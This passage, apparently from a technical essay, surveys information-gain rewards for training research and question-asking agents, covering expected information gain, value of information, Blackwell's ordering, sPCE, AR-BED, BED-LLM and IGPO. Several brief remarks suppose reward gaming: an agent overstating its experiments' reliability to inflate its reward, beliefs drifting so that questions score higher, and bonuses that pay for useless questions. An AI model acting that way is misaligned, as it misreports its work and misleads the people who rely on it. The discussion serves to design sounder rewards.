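A negative result lowers the agent's confidence from 95 percent to 68. Because the agent is now less certain, a reward based on entropy reduction would penalize it for the most surprising result it could have found. DeGroot (1984), in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argues that this is a mistake. Data that spread out someone's beliefs suggest that the earlier beliefs may have been concentrated in the wrong place, and there is no reason to regret having seen them. He proposes measuring a result by how much the observer gains, judged by the posterior, from choosing again after seeing the data instead of keeping the original choice. This measure is never negative. If the choice is what probabilities to state,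 and the score is the logarithm of the probability stated for the truth, DeGroot's measure is the divergence. It gives C's negative result eleven times the reward of its positive one.

DeGroot also defines a retrospective measure, which uses later evidence to evaluate an earlier change of belief. The measure can be negative if the earlier change led away from what now seems true. If the later evidence settles the question completely, the measure equals the amount by which the earlier change raised the log probability of the true answer.

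The averages in the last row must agree. For any given result, the divergence is the rise in log probability averaged over the posterior. The entropy reduction differs from the divergence by $\sum_\theta [p(\theta \mid y) - p(\theta)]\log_2 p(\theta)$, which averages to zero because the posteriors, averaged over all possible results, equal the prior.

All of this assumes that the agent's model of the experiment is correct. Suppose it runs B but believes B to be as reliable as A. Every result then moves its belief to 90 percent or 10 percent, and the entropy reduction and the divergence both equal 0.53 bits. But the new belief favors the right answer only 60 percent of the time, and the log probability of the truth falls by 0.42 bits on average. Only the measure that uses the true answer reveals the error, and in ordinary research that answer isn't known. An agent rewarded on either of the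 other two measures could even learn to increase its reward by overstating how reliable its experiments are.

Realized rewards are also noisy when the model is right. In an example from DeGroot, a measurement falls uniformly between 0 and 3 under one hypothesis and between 1 and 4 under the other. A reading below 1 or above 3 identifies the true hypothesis, and any reading in between gives no information. A cruder experiment records only whether the reading is above 2. Starting from even odds, the full reading yields 0.33 bits on average and the crude one 0.08. Yet the full reading yields nothing two-thirds of the time, while the crude one yields 0.08 bits every time. With only a few rollouts in a group, GRPO could easily push the policy toward the less informative experiment. EIG avoids this problem because it is computed before the run and doesn't depend on which reading occurs.

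### Bits and usefulness

A bit about something trivial counts as much as a bit about something that matters. The value of information corrects for this by asking how much better the agent's later decision $d$ becomes, on average, because it knows the result. With $U(\theta, d)$ for the payoff of decision $d$ when $\theta$ is true,

$$\mathrm{VOI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_d\,\mathbb{E}[U(\theta,d)\mid y]\Big] - \max_d\,\mathbb{E}[U(\theta,d)].$$

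The agent described earlier had time to develop either the filter, with an even chance of adding one point, or another change that reliably adds 0.4. A perfect test of the filter was worth 0.2 points. After a positive result from A, the filter is worth 0.9 points on average, and after a negative result the agent develops the other change and gains 0.4. That averages 0.65 points, against 0.5 without a test, so A is worth 0.15. B is worth nothing because even after a negative result, the filter has a 40 percent chance of adding a point, which is as good on average as the other change. If the change retested in C would also add one point when it works, C is worth nothing despite its 0.12 bits, because a negative result would leave that change worth 0.68 points on average, still well above 0.4.

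Tests with the same EIG can also differ in usefulness. A test that has a 2.9 percent chance of settling the filter question, and otherwise gives no result, has the same EIG as B. But it is worth about 0.006 points, because when it does give a result, that result can change the decision. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) proves more generally that even the first small amount of information has positive value when it comes in the form best suited to a decision, but is almost always worth nothing in the worst form.

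Rewarding the value of information instead of bits requires someone to specify $U$. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, observes that scientists typically have no clear idea of the utility of their results. He shows that maximizing expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility, in which the decision is what probability distribution to report. EIG is thus a reasonable default for a finding that many people may later use in unforeseen ways. That argument is much weaker for an agent tuning one model toward one benchmark, where the payoff is known.

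Entropy is not the only possible default. In 1962 DeGroot proposed that any concave function of the probabilities could serve as a measure of uncertainty. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that every such function that is zero at certainty is the cost of not knowing the truth in some decision. The choice matters for the running example:

| Measure of uncertainty | Reduction from A | Reduction from B | Reduction from C |
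|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Variance, $p(1-p)$ | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Chance of guessing wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

C is expected to reduce entropy much more than B does, and variance slightly more. It is expected to reduce the chance of guessing wrong less than B does, because the agent would bet on the retested change whatever C showed.

A beats B on all three, and would do so on any other concave measure. An agent with A's result can imitate B by flipping the result 37.5 percent of the time, which turns rates of 90 and 10 percent into 60 and 40. So nobody, with any prior and any goal, can do better with B than with A. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) used this kind of comparison to define when one experiment is more informative than another. Blackwell's theorem, which QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains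 with worked numbers, adds the converse. If one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision maker, then some random garbling of its result reproduces the other. The same condition holds exactly when the first experiment reduces every concave measure of uncertainty at least as much. The ordering doesn't depend on the prior, so it treats A and C as equally good instruments, and C teaches less only because there is less left to learn.

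Blackwell's ordering would make an uncontroversial reward if it ranked more pairs of experiments. Suppose the agent trains the same models as in A but calls the result positive only when the difference is large, so that it detects a real gain 50 percent of the time with 0.5 percent false alarms. The EIG of this strict version is 0.29 bits, well below A's 0.53. But a team that will deploy the filter only at 95 percent confidence has no use for A's verdict, which never takes it past 90. The strict version takes it to 99 percent about a quarter of the time. Neither experiment is a garbled form of the other, so which one deserves the higher reward depends on what the team wants to do. (Reporting the measured difference itself would serve both purposes, which is a good argument for not reducing results to verdicts.)

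Experiments also differ in how much compute they use. Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract the cost of a question from its EIG, which here requires an exchange rate between bits and GPU-hours. Dividing EIG by GPU-hours avoids the exchange rate but favors small experiments. Assume the same seed noise as earlier (a standard deviation of one point), a true effect of one point, and a threshold that counts any difference above half a point as positive. Reaching A's error rates then takes about thirteen models per arm, which yields 0.53 bits from 26 training runs, or 0.020 bits per run. One model per arm gives a positive result 64 percent of the time when the effect is real and 36 percent when it isn't, slightly better than B. That yields 0.056 bits from two runs, or 0.028 per run. The first runs of a comparison provide the most information because later runs partly repeat them. Favoring small experiments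 does no harm if the agent keeps adding runs when the answer is unclear and pools the results. But an agent that moves on to a new question after every two runs will gain many bits per GPU-hour without settling any of its questions.

### The first step in a sequence

The design with the highest EIG can be a poor first step. Suppose the agent can take two steps, and there is an even chance that a bug keeps the filter from ever switching on. If the agent runs A first, a useful filter produces a positive result only 50 percent of the time, because half the time it isn't running. The EIG falls to 0.15 bits. The agent could instead check the switch and repair it if necessary. This gives no information about whether the filter helps, so its EIG is zero. A rule that always picks the step with the highest EIG therefore starts with A. If the result is positive, it runs A again. If the result is negative,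 it checks whether the filter was on, because that check now has a higher EIG than a second run. These two steps gain 0.31 bits on average, while checking the switch first and then running A gains 0.53.

The rule would have worked if the designers had included the switch in the hypothesis set, the list of possible answers over which they compute information. The check would then have scored 1 bit, compared with 0.41 for A. But including every nuisance variable in the hypothesis set rewards the agent for learning things irrelevant to the research question.

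The alternative is to reward the whole sequence. DeGroot proves that expected information adds up: the information expected from two experiments equals the information expected from the first plus that expected from the second once the first result is known. This holds for all the measures he considers, although earlier authors had thought it was special to the one based on entropy. Developers can therefore reward information at each step, and the total over a rollout will still be the information gained from start to finish. A policy trained on that total, unlike one trained on each step by itself, can learn to check the switch first.

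### Making the calculation affordable

With two hypotheses and two possible results, EIG can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. The calculation is much harder when the filter's effect and the measured difference can each be any number of points. The agent must then average over many simulated effects and results, and for each simulated result it must average over the possible effects again to find how likely that result was overall. Kriz and colleagues explain that the agent has to repeat this nested calculation for every candidate design, and start over after each experiment because its beliefs have changed.

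*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) moves the heavy computation to training. It uses simulated experiments to train a policy, a neural network that takes the results so far and outputs the next design. Once trained, the network picks designs in milliseconds.

To train the network without computing posteriors, Foster and colleagues use a contrastive bound called sequential prior contrastive estimation (sPCE). The training program draws a truth $\theta_0$ from the prior and simulates a complete sequence of designs and results, with the policy choosing the designs. It then draws $L$ decoys, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_L$, from the same prior and works out $q_i$, the probability of the simulated results if $\theta_i$ were true. The score measures how much better the truth explains those results than the average member of the lineup does:

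$$\mathrm{sPCE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q_0}{(q_0+q_1+\dots+q_L)/(L+1)}\right].$$

This average never exceeds the true EIG of the whole sequence and approaches it as the number of decoys grows. For experiment A, whose true EIG is 0.53 bits, one decoy gives 0.27 and three give 0.41. Because the truth is always in the lineup, the score also cannot exceed $\log_2(L+1)$. With one decoy the limit is one bit, and a score of ten bits would take at least 1,023 decoys. A policy that must distinguish many similar hypotheses therefore needs a large lineup, or its reward will stop growing before it has told them apart.

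The bound needs a likelihood for every decoy, which the equations supply in a physics simulation. But no equation gives the probability of a benchmark score under the hypothesis that the filter works by removing duplicates, so developers must assume a noise model or have a language model estimate the probabilities. A network trained this way is also limited by the accuracy of the simulation it was trained in. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by periodically updating the policy with incoming data during the real experiment, and reports better and more robust decisions than existing approaches.

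### When a language model writes the hypotheses

The discussion so far takes the hypotheses as given, but a research agent usually has to come up with its own. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a numerical program. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, proposes model families, which are equations with unknown constants. The program fits the constants and weights each family by its evidence, which is the probability of the data under that family, averaged over the prior range of its constants. It keeps up to twelve families and runs the experiment with the highest EIG over them. The language model then receives the updated weights and the places where each equation fits badly, and proposes three more families.

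An experiment can help to decide which family $M$ is right or to pin down the family's constants $\Theta_M$. The EIG of a design, given the data $\mathcal{D}$ so far, splits into exactly these parts:

$$I(Y; M, \Theta_M \mid \mathcal{D}) = I(Y; M \mid \mathcal{D}) + I(Y; \Theta_M \mid M, \mathcal{D}).$$

In one family, the gain from the data filter might be the same for models of every size, and in another it might shrink as models grow. Training a much larger model would distinguish between the families. More runs at the original size would mostly refine the estimate of the gain at that size.

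On four sets of simulated science problems, the full system ended with lower prediction error than several existing agents and a language model working directly from the data. To test the design rule itself, Yuh and colleagues changed only how the system chose experiments. In an early round on BoxingGym, a set of ecological and statistical problems, the final error was 0.057 with random designs, 0.017 with designs targeting constants only, 0.011 with designs targeting families only, and 0.010 with designs targeting both (the joint rule). On ForceBench, which concerns laws of force and motion, the error with random designs was about 400 times that of the joint rule. In a later round on ForceBench, the joint rule was well ahead midway, but the other methods nearly caught up by the end. The joint rule probably helps, but with only 15 runs per rule in each round, it is still unclear by how much.

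An early test on enzyme reactions shows that it matters which quantity the information gain is measured for. The system measured reaction rates, which depend on temperature and acidity as well as the underlying chemistry. Designs chosen for EIG gave the most accurate predictions of the measured rate in all nine tasks, but they were best for the underlying chemical law alone in only four. A language model that fitted no equations was best in another four.

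The family weights are also relative to the current pool. If the right equation is missing, more data can make the system confident in a wrong one, and it will use experiments to distinguish between wrong equations. In one run that Yuh and colleagues trace, the correct equation entered the pool only at the ninth observation. Even when they added the correct equation to every pool by hand, the evidence calculation selected it in 184 of 217 runs, compared with 172 for the language model's own judgment. On one benchmark, NewtonBench, the language model did better, with 63 correct out of 70 against 55 for the evidence calculation.

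A wrong assumption about noise can similarly cause the design rule to overvalue an experiment. Two of the four simulators return exactly the same number whenever the agent repeats an experiment, but the fitting program assumes fresh noise each time. An EIG computed on that assumption is positive for a repeat that can't provide any new information. A machine learning agent would make the same mistake if it reran the data-filter comparison with the same random seeds and counted the identical scores as new evidence.

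## Training language models on information-gain rewards

Yuh and colleagues used EIG to choose experiments but did not train the language model that proposed the hypotheses. EIG can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that a model learns to propose informative experiments itself. This is convenient to try in games, web search and simulated medical interviews, where an experiment is a question or query that takes seconds to run.

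### A policy trained on EIG

Kriz and colleagues used their method, AR-BED, to train a small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, on Twenty Questions, in which a player has twenty questions to identify a hidden target. They fixed a hypothesis set of 200 animals and used 100 of them as training targets. They had GPT-5 play 250 games with those targets, then cut the games off at various points to obtain 1,200 unfinished ones. Training then repeats four steps.

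1. The policy reads an unfinished game, writes out its reasoning and asks a question. It does this eight times for each game.
2. GPT-5 estimates, for the animals on the list, the probability that the answer would be yes, no or maybe.
3. A program weights the animals by how well they fit the earlier answers, then computes the question's EIG over all the animals and all three answers.
4. GRPO compares the eight rewards and makes the better-rewarded reasoning and questions more likely.

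After training, the policy plays without the list and without GPT-5's probability estimates.

The alternative in step 3 is to reward the realized gain, using the actual target and its answer, which lets luck back into the reward. Suppose eight equally likely animals remain and the target happens to be the okapi. Asking "Is it an okapi?" then earns 3 bits, although its EIG is only 0.54, while a question that splits the animals four and four earns 1 bit. With $h$ for the game so far and $x$ for the question, the variance of the realized reward splits into two parts:

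$$\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{real}}) = \operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{EIG}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{real}} \mid h, x)\big].$$

Averaging over all targets and answers removes the last term, which is luck, and keeps the differences between questions.

In the experiment, the expected reward did better than the realized reward in three of four categories. On animals that had not been training targets, it raised the average information per question from 0.42 to 0.48 bits and the share of games solved from 34.0 to 43.3 percent. On celebrities, the realized reward did better, with 23.3 percent of games solved, against 17.3 percent.

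Lower variance may not explain the whole difference. The formula assumes that targets come from the same distribution as the hypothesis set, but half the animals on the list never served as targets. Kriz and colleagues show that the realized reward then also favors questions for which the share of yes answers differs between the targets and the full list. If the answer is yes for 20 of the 100 targets and for none of the other animals, the question has an EIG of 0.47 bits over the list, but its realized reward averages 0.79 bits. The comparison also uses only one trained model per reward, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

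The trained policy solved more games than the untrained model in all four categories, although it had trained only on animals. Learning to reason before asking seems to have mattered, since a version trained to ask questions without reasoning did worse than the untrained model on plants, though it improved on celebrities and countries. Reasoning without the training lowered the untrained model's solve rate in every category. Even the best policy is far from perfect play, since a player who always halved the remaining animals would need only eight questions to identify one of the 200.

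Kriz and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over to MediQ, a benchmark that simulates a medical interview. They trained a separate policy on Twenty Questions about diseases, with 50 diseases each from dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology. The policy then asked five questions of GPT-5, which played the patient, and a separate GPT-5 model chose among four answers. On 95 dermatology cases whose diagnoses were not on the training list, accuracy rose from 90.5 percent with the untrained policy to 94.7 percent. On 92 cases from specialties outside the training set, it rose from 84.8 to 90.2 percent.

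These gains amount to four more correct diagnoses in one group and five more in the other, and each percentage has a standard error of two to four points. The model choosing the diagnosis also gave the correct one a higher probability in both groups (79.2 percent against 76.0, and 78.1 against 72.8), so the trained policy probably asked somewhat better questions. The task changed from a yes-or-no game to open-ended interviewing, but the policy was identifying diseases in both.

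### Training on the wrong hypothesis set

The reward in AR-BED measures information about the animals on the list, so the quality of the reward depends on the quality of the list. Kriz and colleagues tested this by training one policy with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals, drawing each policy's training targets from its own list. At test time, they told both policies only that the target was an animal.

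"Is it a mammal?" is a strong question for a player who knows only that much. But its EIG is about zero on the mammals-only list because the answer is always yes, so training with that list did not reward the policy for asking it.

The team then tested both policies on 25 mammals and 25 other animals that neither had trained on. On the other animals, the mammals-trained policy did much worse than the animals-trained one, and worse than the model before training. Even on mammals, it did worse than the animals-trained policy. Across all animal targets, training only on mammals lowered the information per question from 0.48 to 0.35 bits and the solve rate from 41.3 to 16.7 percent. Results on plants, celebrities and countries fell too.

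The experiment changed both the list and the training targets, so it doesn't show which change made the mammals-trained policy perform worse. The number of hypotheses was not the cause, since both lists had 100. In a separate comparison, doubling the varied list to 200 animals raised the solve rate on animals only from 41.3 to 43.3 percent, but raised it on plants from 28.0 to 40.7 percent. Kriz and colleagues suggest that varied animals expose the policy to more kinds of distinguishing features, which would explain why the mammals-trained policy did worse on mammals as well.

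The hypothesis set could also leave out the data filter's switch. Training on one-step EIG would then teach the agent never to check the switch, and the reward would look normal throughout training.

### Looking more than one step ahead

One remedy, as described earlier, is to reward a whole sequence of steps. Kriz and colleagues do this by letting the current policy continue for up to $K$ steps and adding up the EIGs, with a discount $\gamma$ on later ones:

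$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k\, \mathrm{EIG}_{t+k}.$$

One experiment tested the idea on a puzzle called Cube-NM, which has 32 possible diseases and three equally likely contexts. Each context has its own block of eight informative tests. One further test reveals the context but carries no information about the disease, so its one-step expected information gain (EIG) is zero. A small model trained with $K=1$ (the one-step policy) learned to start with a disease test, while one trained with $K=2$ (the two-step policy) learned to start with the context test almost every time. After one test, the two-step policy had solved 3.1 percent of cases and the one-step policy 5.2 percent. After five tests, the two-step policy had solved 75.0 percent and the one-step policy 30.2 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap after five tests is large and in the predicted direction.

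Looking ahead helped much less in Twenty Questions, because a good next question usually exists whatever the last answer was. The best multi-step policy gained less than 0.02 bits more per question than the one-step policy, measured over three questions. In simulated games, Kriz and colleagues also compared picking the first question for its immediate EIG with picking it for the information expected after two questions. After two questions, 28.0 animals remained possible with the first method and 25.8 with the second. Machine learning research is probably closer to Cube-NM, since many of its steps, such as fixing a bug or measuring seed noise, serve mainly to make later experiments informative.

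### Taking beliefs from the model itself

AR-BED requires a set of hypotheses in advance, which a research agent rarely has. BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues, requires neither this set nor training. At each turn, a language model lists possible targets and proposes questions. A program then computes each question's EIG from the model's answer probabilities and picks the one with the highest. Before each calculation, the program discards any target that the model classifies as incompatible with an earlier answer.

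Across 18 combinations of model and category, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for its next question. On animals, the success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rose from 45 to 93 percent. GPT-4o reached only 70 percent when it used its own judgment to pick the most informative of the same candidate questions. With the EIG calculation but without the step that discards incompatible targets, it fell to 25 percent, well below the 45 percent it reached without help. The EIG calculation is therefore valuable only if the beliefs it uses are sound.

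Small models have less accurate beliefs. Kriz and colleagues ran BED-LLM on the untrained Gemma model and found only modest gains, and in some categories the model did worse than it ordinarily does. BED-LLM was also slow, taking 2,376 seconds per game against 38.9 for AR-BED. The slowness is a minor problem for a research agent, because about forty minutes spread over up to twenty choices is short compared with experiments that each occupy several GPUs for hours.

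Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, combined the two approaches. They trained a policy on EIG, as AR-BED does, but took the hypotheses and answer probabilities from the policy model itself, as BED-LLM does. They also added an outcome reward of +5 for naming the target and −1 for any other question, averaged over a window of three questions with a mild discount. The outcome reward dominates the total, because an immediate correct guess scores about 2.8 points more than three unsuccessful questions after averaging, while the information reward for a question is at most 1 point. They switched off the information reward for the first half of training because the model seldom guessed and had to learn to do so first.

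The method more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model on two new categories. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. There was little sign of transfer to MediQ, which the models were not specifically trained for. Accuracy there rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent for the smaller model and from 54.1 to 54.2 percent for the larger. Hartmann and colleagues left separating the effects of the two rewards to future work. Kriz and colleagues trained their Gemma model with the same kind of self-supplied beliefs but no outcome reward. It beat the untrained model only when they let it reason at test time. The outcome reward may therefore account for much of the original gain, although the two teams used different models.

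A model that supplies its own beliefs also makes its training reward drift. Write $\phi$ for the model's weights and $R_\phi(\tau)$ for the information reward of a game $\tau$. Kriz and colleagues show that the direction of improvement has two parts:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\phi(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(\tau)\big].$$

Following the first part makes high-scoring questions more likely, while following the second changes the model's beliefs so that the same questions score higher. Ordinary GRPO follows only the first, but the beliefs shift anyway because the same weights produce both the questions and the beliefs. For example, if the model becomes more certain how each target would answer, it attributes less of the uncertainty to noise, and the EIG of the same question rises. Using a separate, fixed likelihood model prevents this.

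### Rewarding progress toward a known answer

When developers know the correct answer, they can reward a step for making that answer more probable. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, do this for agents that search the web to answer factual questions. In their method, IGPO, the reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi(a \mid h_t) - \log \pi(a \mid h_{t-1}),$$

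where $a$ is the correct answer, $h_t$ is everything in the rollout up to turn $t$, and $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that answer. (They average the logarithm over the answer's tokens, so long answers do not dominate.) This is the rise in log probability of the truth from the previous section, applied to each search. The final turn earns an ordinary outcome reward for how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one.

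IGPO helps most on hard questions, where every rollout in a group may give a wrong answer and earn the same outcome reward. It still rewards a search that brought the policy closer to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues report that agents trained with IGPO are more accurate than agents trained on outcomes alone, and that efficiency improves most in small models.

A later comparison in *LOTAPO* (2026) found a smaller advantage for IGPO, whose answers exactly matched the correct one 27.3 percent of the time across seven datasets, about one point more than the best agent trained on outcomes. IGPO scores each search as soon as it finishes, so it cannot credit evidence that becomes useful only in light of something found later. *LOTAPO* instead waits until the rollout is over, deletes one search at a time, and measures how the probability of the correct answer changes. This raised exact matches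 by another 5.3 points. Immediate scoring might easily undervalue a research agent's control experiment too, if the experiment's value becomes clear only after the next result.

Both methods can reward useful work that ends in failure. *InfoPO* (2026) calls it an honorable failure when an agent asks a user the right questions but then carries out the task badly. Standard GRPO gives such a rollout no credit. *InfoPO* measures how much the agent's next action would change if the user's reply were hidden, so a useful question earns credit even if the task fails. In *CIGPO* (2026), which rewards agents for reading evidence, rollouts with correct answers earned an average information reward of 4.06, and those with wrong answers still earned 2.10. Easy questions may account for some of the difference. Rewarding a rollout with a wrong answer is desirable if the agent found good evidence and then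 made a slip, but less so if it learned to collect evidence without using it.

In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) reward retrieval that makes the correct answer more likely. Their system, InfoReasoner, samples twelve answers with and without the retrieved text, and groups answers that mean the same thing. They add the rise in log probability of the group that contains the correct answer to the outcome reward, with a weight $\lambda$. They also considered rewarding the fall in entropy over the groups, which measures the model's uncertainty and does not require the correct answer. They decided against it because a misleading document can make the model confident in a wrong answer, which lowers entropy just as confidence in a right one does.

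| Weight on information ($\lambda$) | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9% |
| 0.2 | 32.7% |
| 0.4 | 31.5% |
| 0.6 | 34.6% |
| 0.8 | 30.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a weight of 0.6 on the information reward is best and adds 4.7 points. But scores in the table rise and fall across the weights, which looks more like variation between training runs than a smooth optimum. They also chose the best weight on the same benchmarks they report, so 4.7 points is probably an overestimate (the winner's curse). All five positive weights still beat zero, by an average of 2.3 points, which is a better estimate of the information reward's contribution.

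### Whether gathering information can help

An information reward is useful only if information can improve the agent's decisions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) propose checking this before training. They built three simulated clinical tasks in which an agent asks about a patient's findings, loses 0.03 points for each question, and then commits to a treatment. Because they wrote the simulators, they could compute the best possible policy exactly.

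Their first check compares that policy with the best fixed treatment given without asking anything:

$$\text{headroom} = V_{\text{best policy}} - \max_a\, \mathbb{E}[U(\mu, a)],$$

where $\mu$ is the patient's hidden condition and $U(\mu,a)$ is the payoff of treatment $a$. This is the value of information for the whole sequence of questions, after subtracting their cost. In the data-filter example, a decisive test offered a headroom of 0.2 points. If the agent could run only the single-seed comparison B, which never changes the decision, the headroom would be zero and there would be no reason to train it to test.

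The other check tests whether the untrained policy already produces some good attempts, because training can only reinforce attempts that occur. It samples twelve attempts per case and counts the cases in which at least one comes within 0.03 points of the best policy.

The diagnostics task passed both checks, with a headroom of 0.161 points. Murphy and Saenz then trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on it with two different rewards, using three runs for each. An outcome reward raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285, but questions per case fell from 2.5 to 1.8, further below the best policy's 3.9. Adding a bonus for reducing entropy about the patient's condition raised the score to 0.313, with 2.1 questions per case. For moderate-risk patients, at least one of twelve attempts was near-optimal in 67 percent of cases with the bonus and 38 percent without it. The final scores exclude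 the bonus, so the improvement is not just extra reward from the bonus itself. But the difference in average score is modest, and the two sets of runs overlap. The test set also had only two high-risk patients, too few to show how either reward affects performance in emergencies.

Passing the checks doesn't guarantee that training will help. In another experiment, the team began with a model that had seen too few emergencies in its supervised training. It could still produce a near-optimal attempt for each of 14 high-risk patients in twelve tries. After reinforcement learning with the information bonus, it could do so for only two of them. Its average score on these patients improved because it avoided the worst treatments more often, but training had shifted it toward a shorter procedure and away from the good one it had occasionally used before.

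The dosing task had less room for improvement, at 0.075 points, and the results depended heavily on the weight of the bonus. Each row below comes from one training run, and the scores again exclude the bonus.

| Policy | Questions per case | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.76 | −0.022 |
| Outcome reward only | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| Bonus weight 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| Bonus weight 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
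| Bonus weight 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The best policy asks about 2.8 questions. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the trained policy asked close to that many but scored lower than with no bonus, so it was probably asking the wrong questions or using the answers badly. A useful question in this task reduces entropy by about 0.33 nats, the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. At a weight of 0.1, that question adds a bonus of 0.033 points, just above the 0.03-point penalty for asking. At 0.2, the bonus is 0.066, so asking raises the agent's total reward even if the answer could not change the treatment.

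### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses avoid this problem, in a theorem that *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) restates. Give every state $s$, meaning everything that has happened in the episode so far, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its potential. The bonus for a step is the change in potential, with the later value discounted by $\gamma$:

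$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ does not depend on what the agent does, so if the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the bonuses change every policy's total reward by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, but the agent gets feedback earlier.

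To turn information into such a bonus, take negative entropy as the potential, $\Phi(s_t) = -\lambda H_t$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the beliefs after $t$ steps. Without discounting, the bonus becomes

$$F_t = \lambda\,(H_t - H_{t+1}),$$

which is the entropy-reduction bonus that Murphy and Saenz used. These bonuses add up to $\lambda(H_0 - H_T)$, the initial entropy minus the final entropy. The final entropy depends on what the agent does, so the condition fails. An agent with outcome reward $R$ now maximizes the average of $R - \lambda H_T$, which means that it earns points for certainty itself. Murphy and Saenz accordingly do not claim that their bonus preserves the best policy.

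Developers can restore the guarantee by adding a final reward of $\lambda H_T$, which brings the total information reward to $\lambda H_0$ for every policy. In the earlier example, the dosing question cannot change the treatment. With a weight of 0.2 and no correction, an agent that asks it gains 0.066 points and receives a penalty of 0.03, for a net gain of 0.036. With the correction, the lower final entropy reduces the final reward by the same 0.066, leaving a net loss of 0.03.

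The correction also prevents the bonus from changing which experiment is best, which the designers of a research agent may want it to do. If the data filter does nothing, outcome rewards in a short episode favor the retest C over the controlled comparison A, and a corrected bonus preserves that ranking. It can still speed up learning in long projects, where negative results already lead to higher rewards later. To make A the best choice in a short episode, designers have to change the agent's objective and accept that they are rewarding certainty itself.

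If the potential is the log probability of the correct answer, as in IGPO, the leftover term rewards confidence in that answer, which is much less harmful than rewarding confidence whether or not the answer is correct. *TIPS* (Xie et al.) uses a potential of this kind for search agents and takes the probability from a separate teacher model. Xie et al. describe the resulting guidance as policy-invariant and report that it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average exact-match score by 11.8 percent over a standard outcome-trained baseline.

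The theorem concerns total rewards, which GRPO does not train on directly. If each rollout receives a single reward, the corrected bonuses add the same constant to every rollout in the group. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group mean, so the bonus has no effect. The bonus can help only if training credits each turn separately.

IGPO does so, but it also subtracts the group's average gain per turn, $\mu$, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma$. Without discounting, the normalized gains of a rollout with $n$ searches add up to

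$$\frac{\log \pi(a \mid h_n) - \log \pi(a \mid h_0) - n\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The term $n\mu$ depends on how many searches the agent made. Suppose one rollout gains 1 nat in a single search, and another gains 0.5 nats in each of two. Both end with the same belief and the same total gain, but after normalization the first totals +1.41 and the second −1.41. Normalization therefore favors fewer searches here, which may be reasonable, but the designers never chose that preference. It reverses when the average search makes the correct answer less likely.

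Normalization also weakens the designers' control over an uncorrected bonus. If all the rollouts in a group have the same outcome reward, their total rewards differ only because of the information bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the advantages just as large when the bonus has a weight of 0.001 as when it has a weight of 1.

### From questions to machine learning experiments

An agent playing Twenty Questions has several advantages over one testing a data filter. Someone can list the animals in advance, and a language model can already answer most questions about them. Each question takes one turn and receives a direct reply. For the filter, the hypothesis set would have to include the ways it could help, do harm or fail to run, and the likelihood model would have to assign a probability to each measured difference under each hypothesis. The agent also writes the code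 that produces the result, so it partly determines how reliable that result is.

Work from late 2026 has improved the rewards but still applies them to conversation. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to find out what a user wants. Its reward combines the information gained from each question with an estimate of how well the rest of the conversation will go. The paper caps the immediate reward so that one unusually productive question doesn't dominate training.

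Compute may be less of an obstacle than it first appears. A one-step EIG reward depends on the proposed design and the likelihood model, so developers can score a design without running it. Kriz and colleagues scored at least 32,000 questions this way in a single training run, whereas Si and colleagues had to run every idea they rewarded. But no real result corrects a mistaken likelihood model during training, so the policy learns to propose designs that the model scores too highly.

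The likelihood model can be simple for a narrow question. If the agent only has to find out whether the filter adds a point, developers can treat seed noise as normally distributed, calculate the probability of every measured difference, and use this model to train an agent to prefer A to B. They would still need to measure the noise and include the possibility that the filter never ran. There is no ready-made likelihood model for the question of why the filter helps.

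## Rewarding accurate predictions of experimental results

A prediction reward needs only a forecast and a result, whereas an information reward needs a likelihood model that covers every hypothesis. Before running the controlled comparison A, for example, the agent might write down a 30 percent chance that the data filter raises the average score by at least half a point. A forecast recorded before the run is called a registered prediction. A formula then scores it against the result. If the filter fails, an agent that expected failure earns more than one that expected success, so a negative result no longer lowers the reward by itself.

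### Why honest forecasts earn the most

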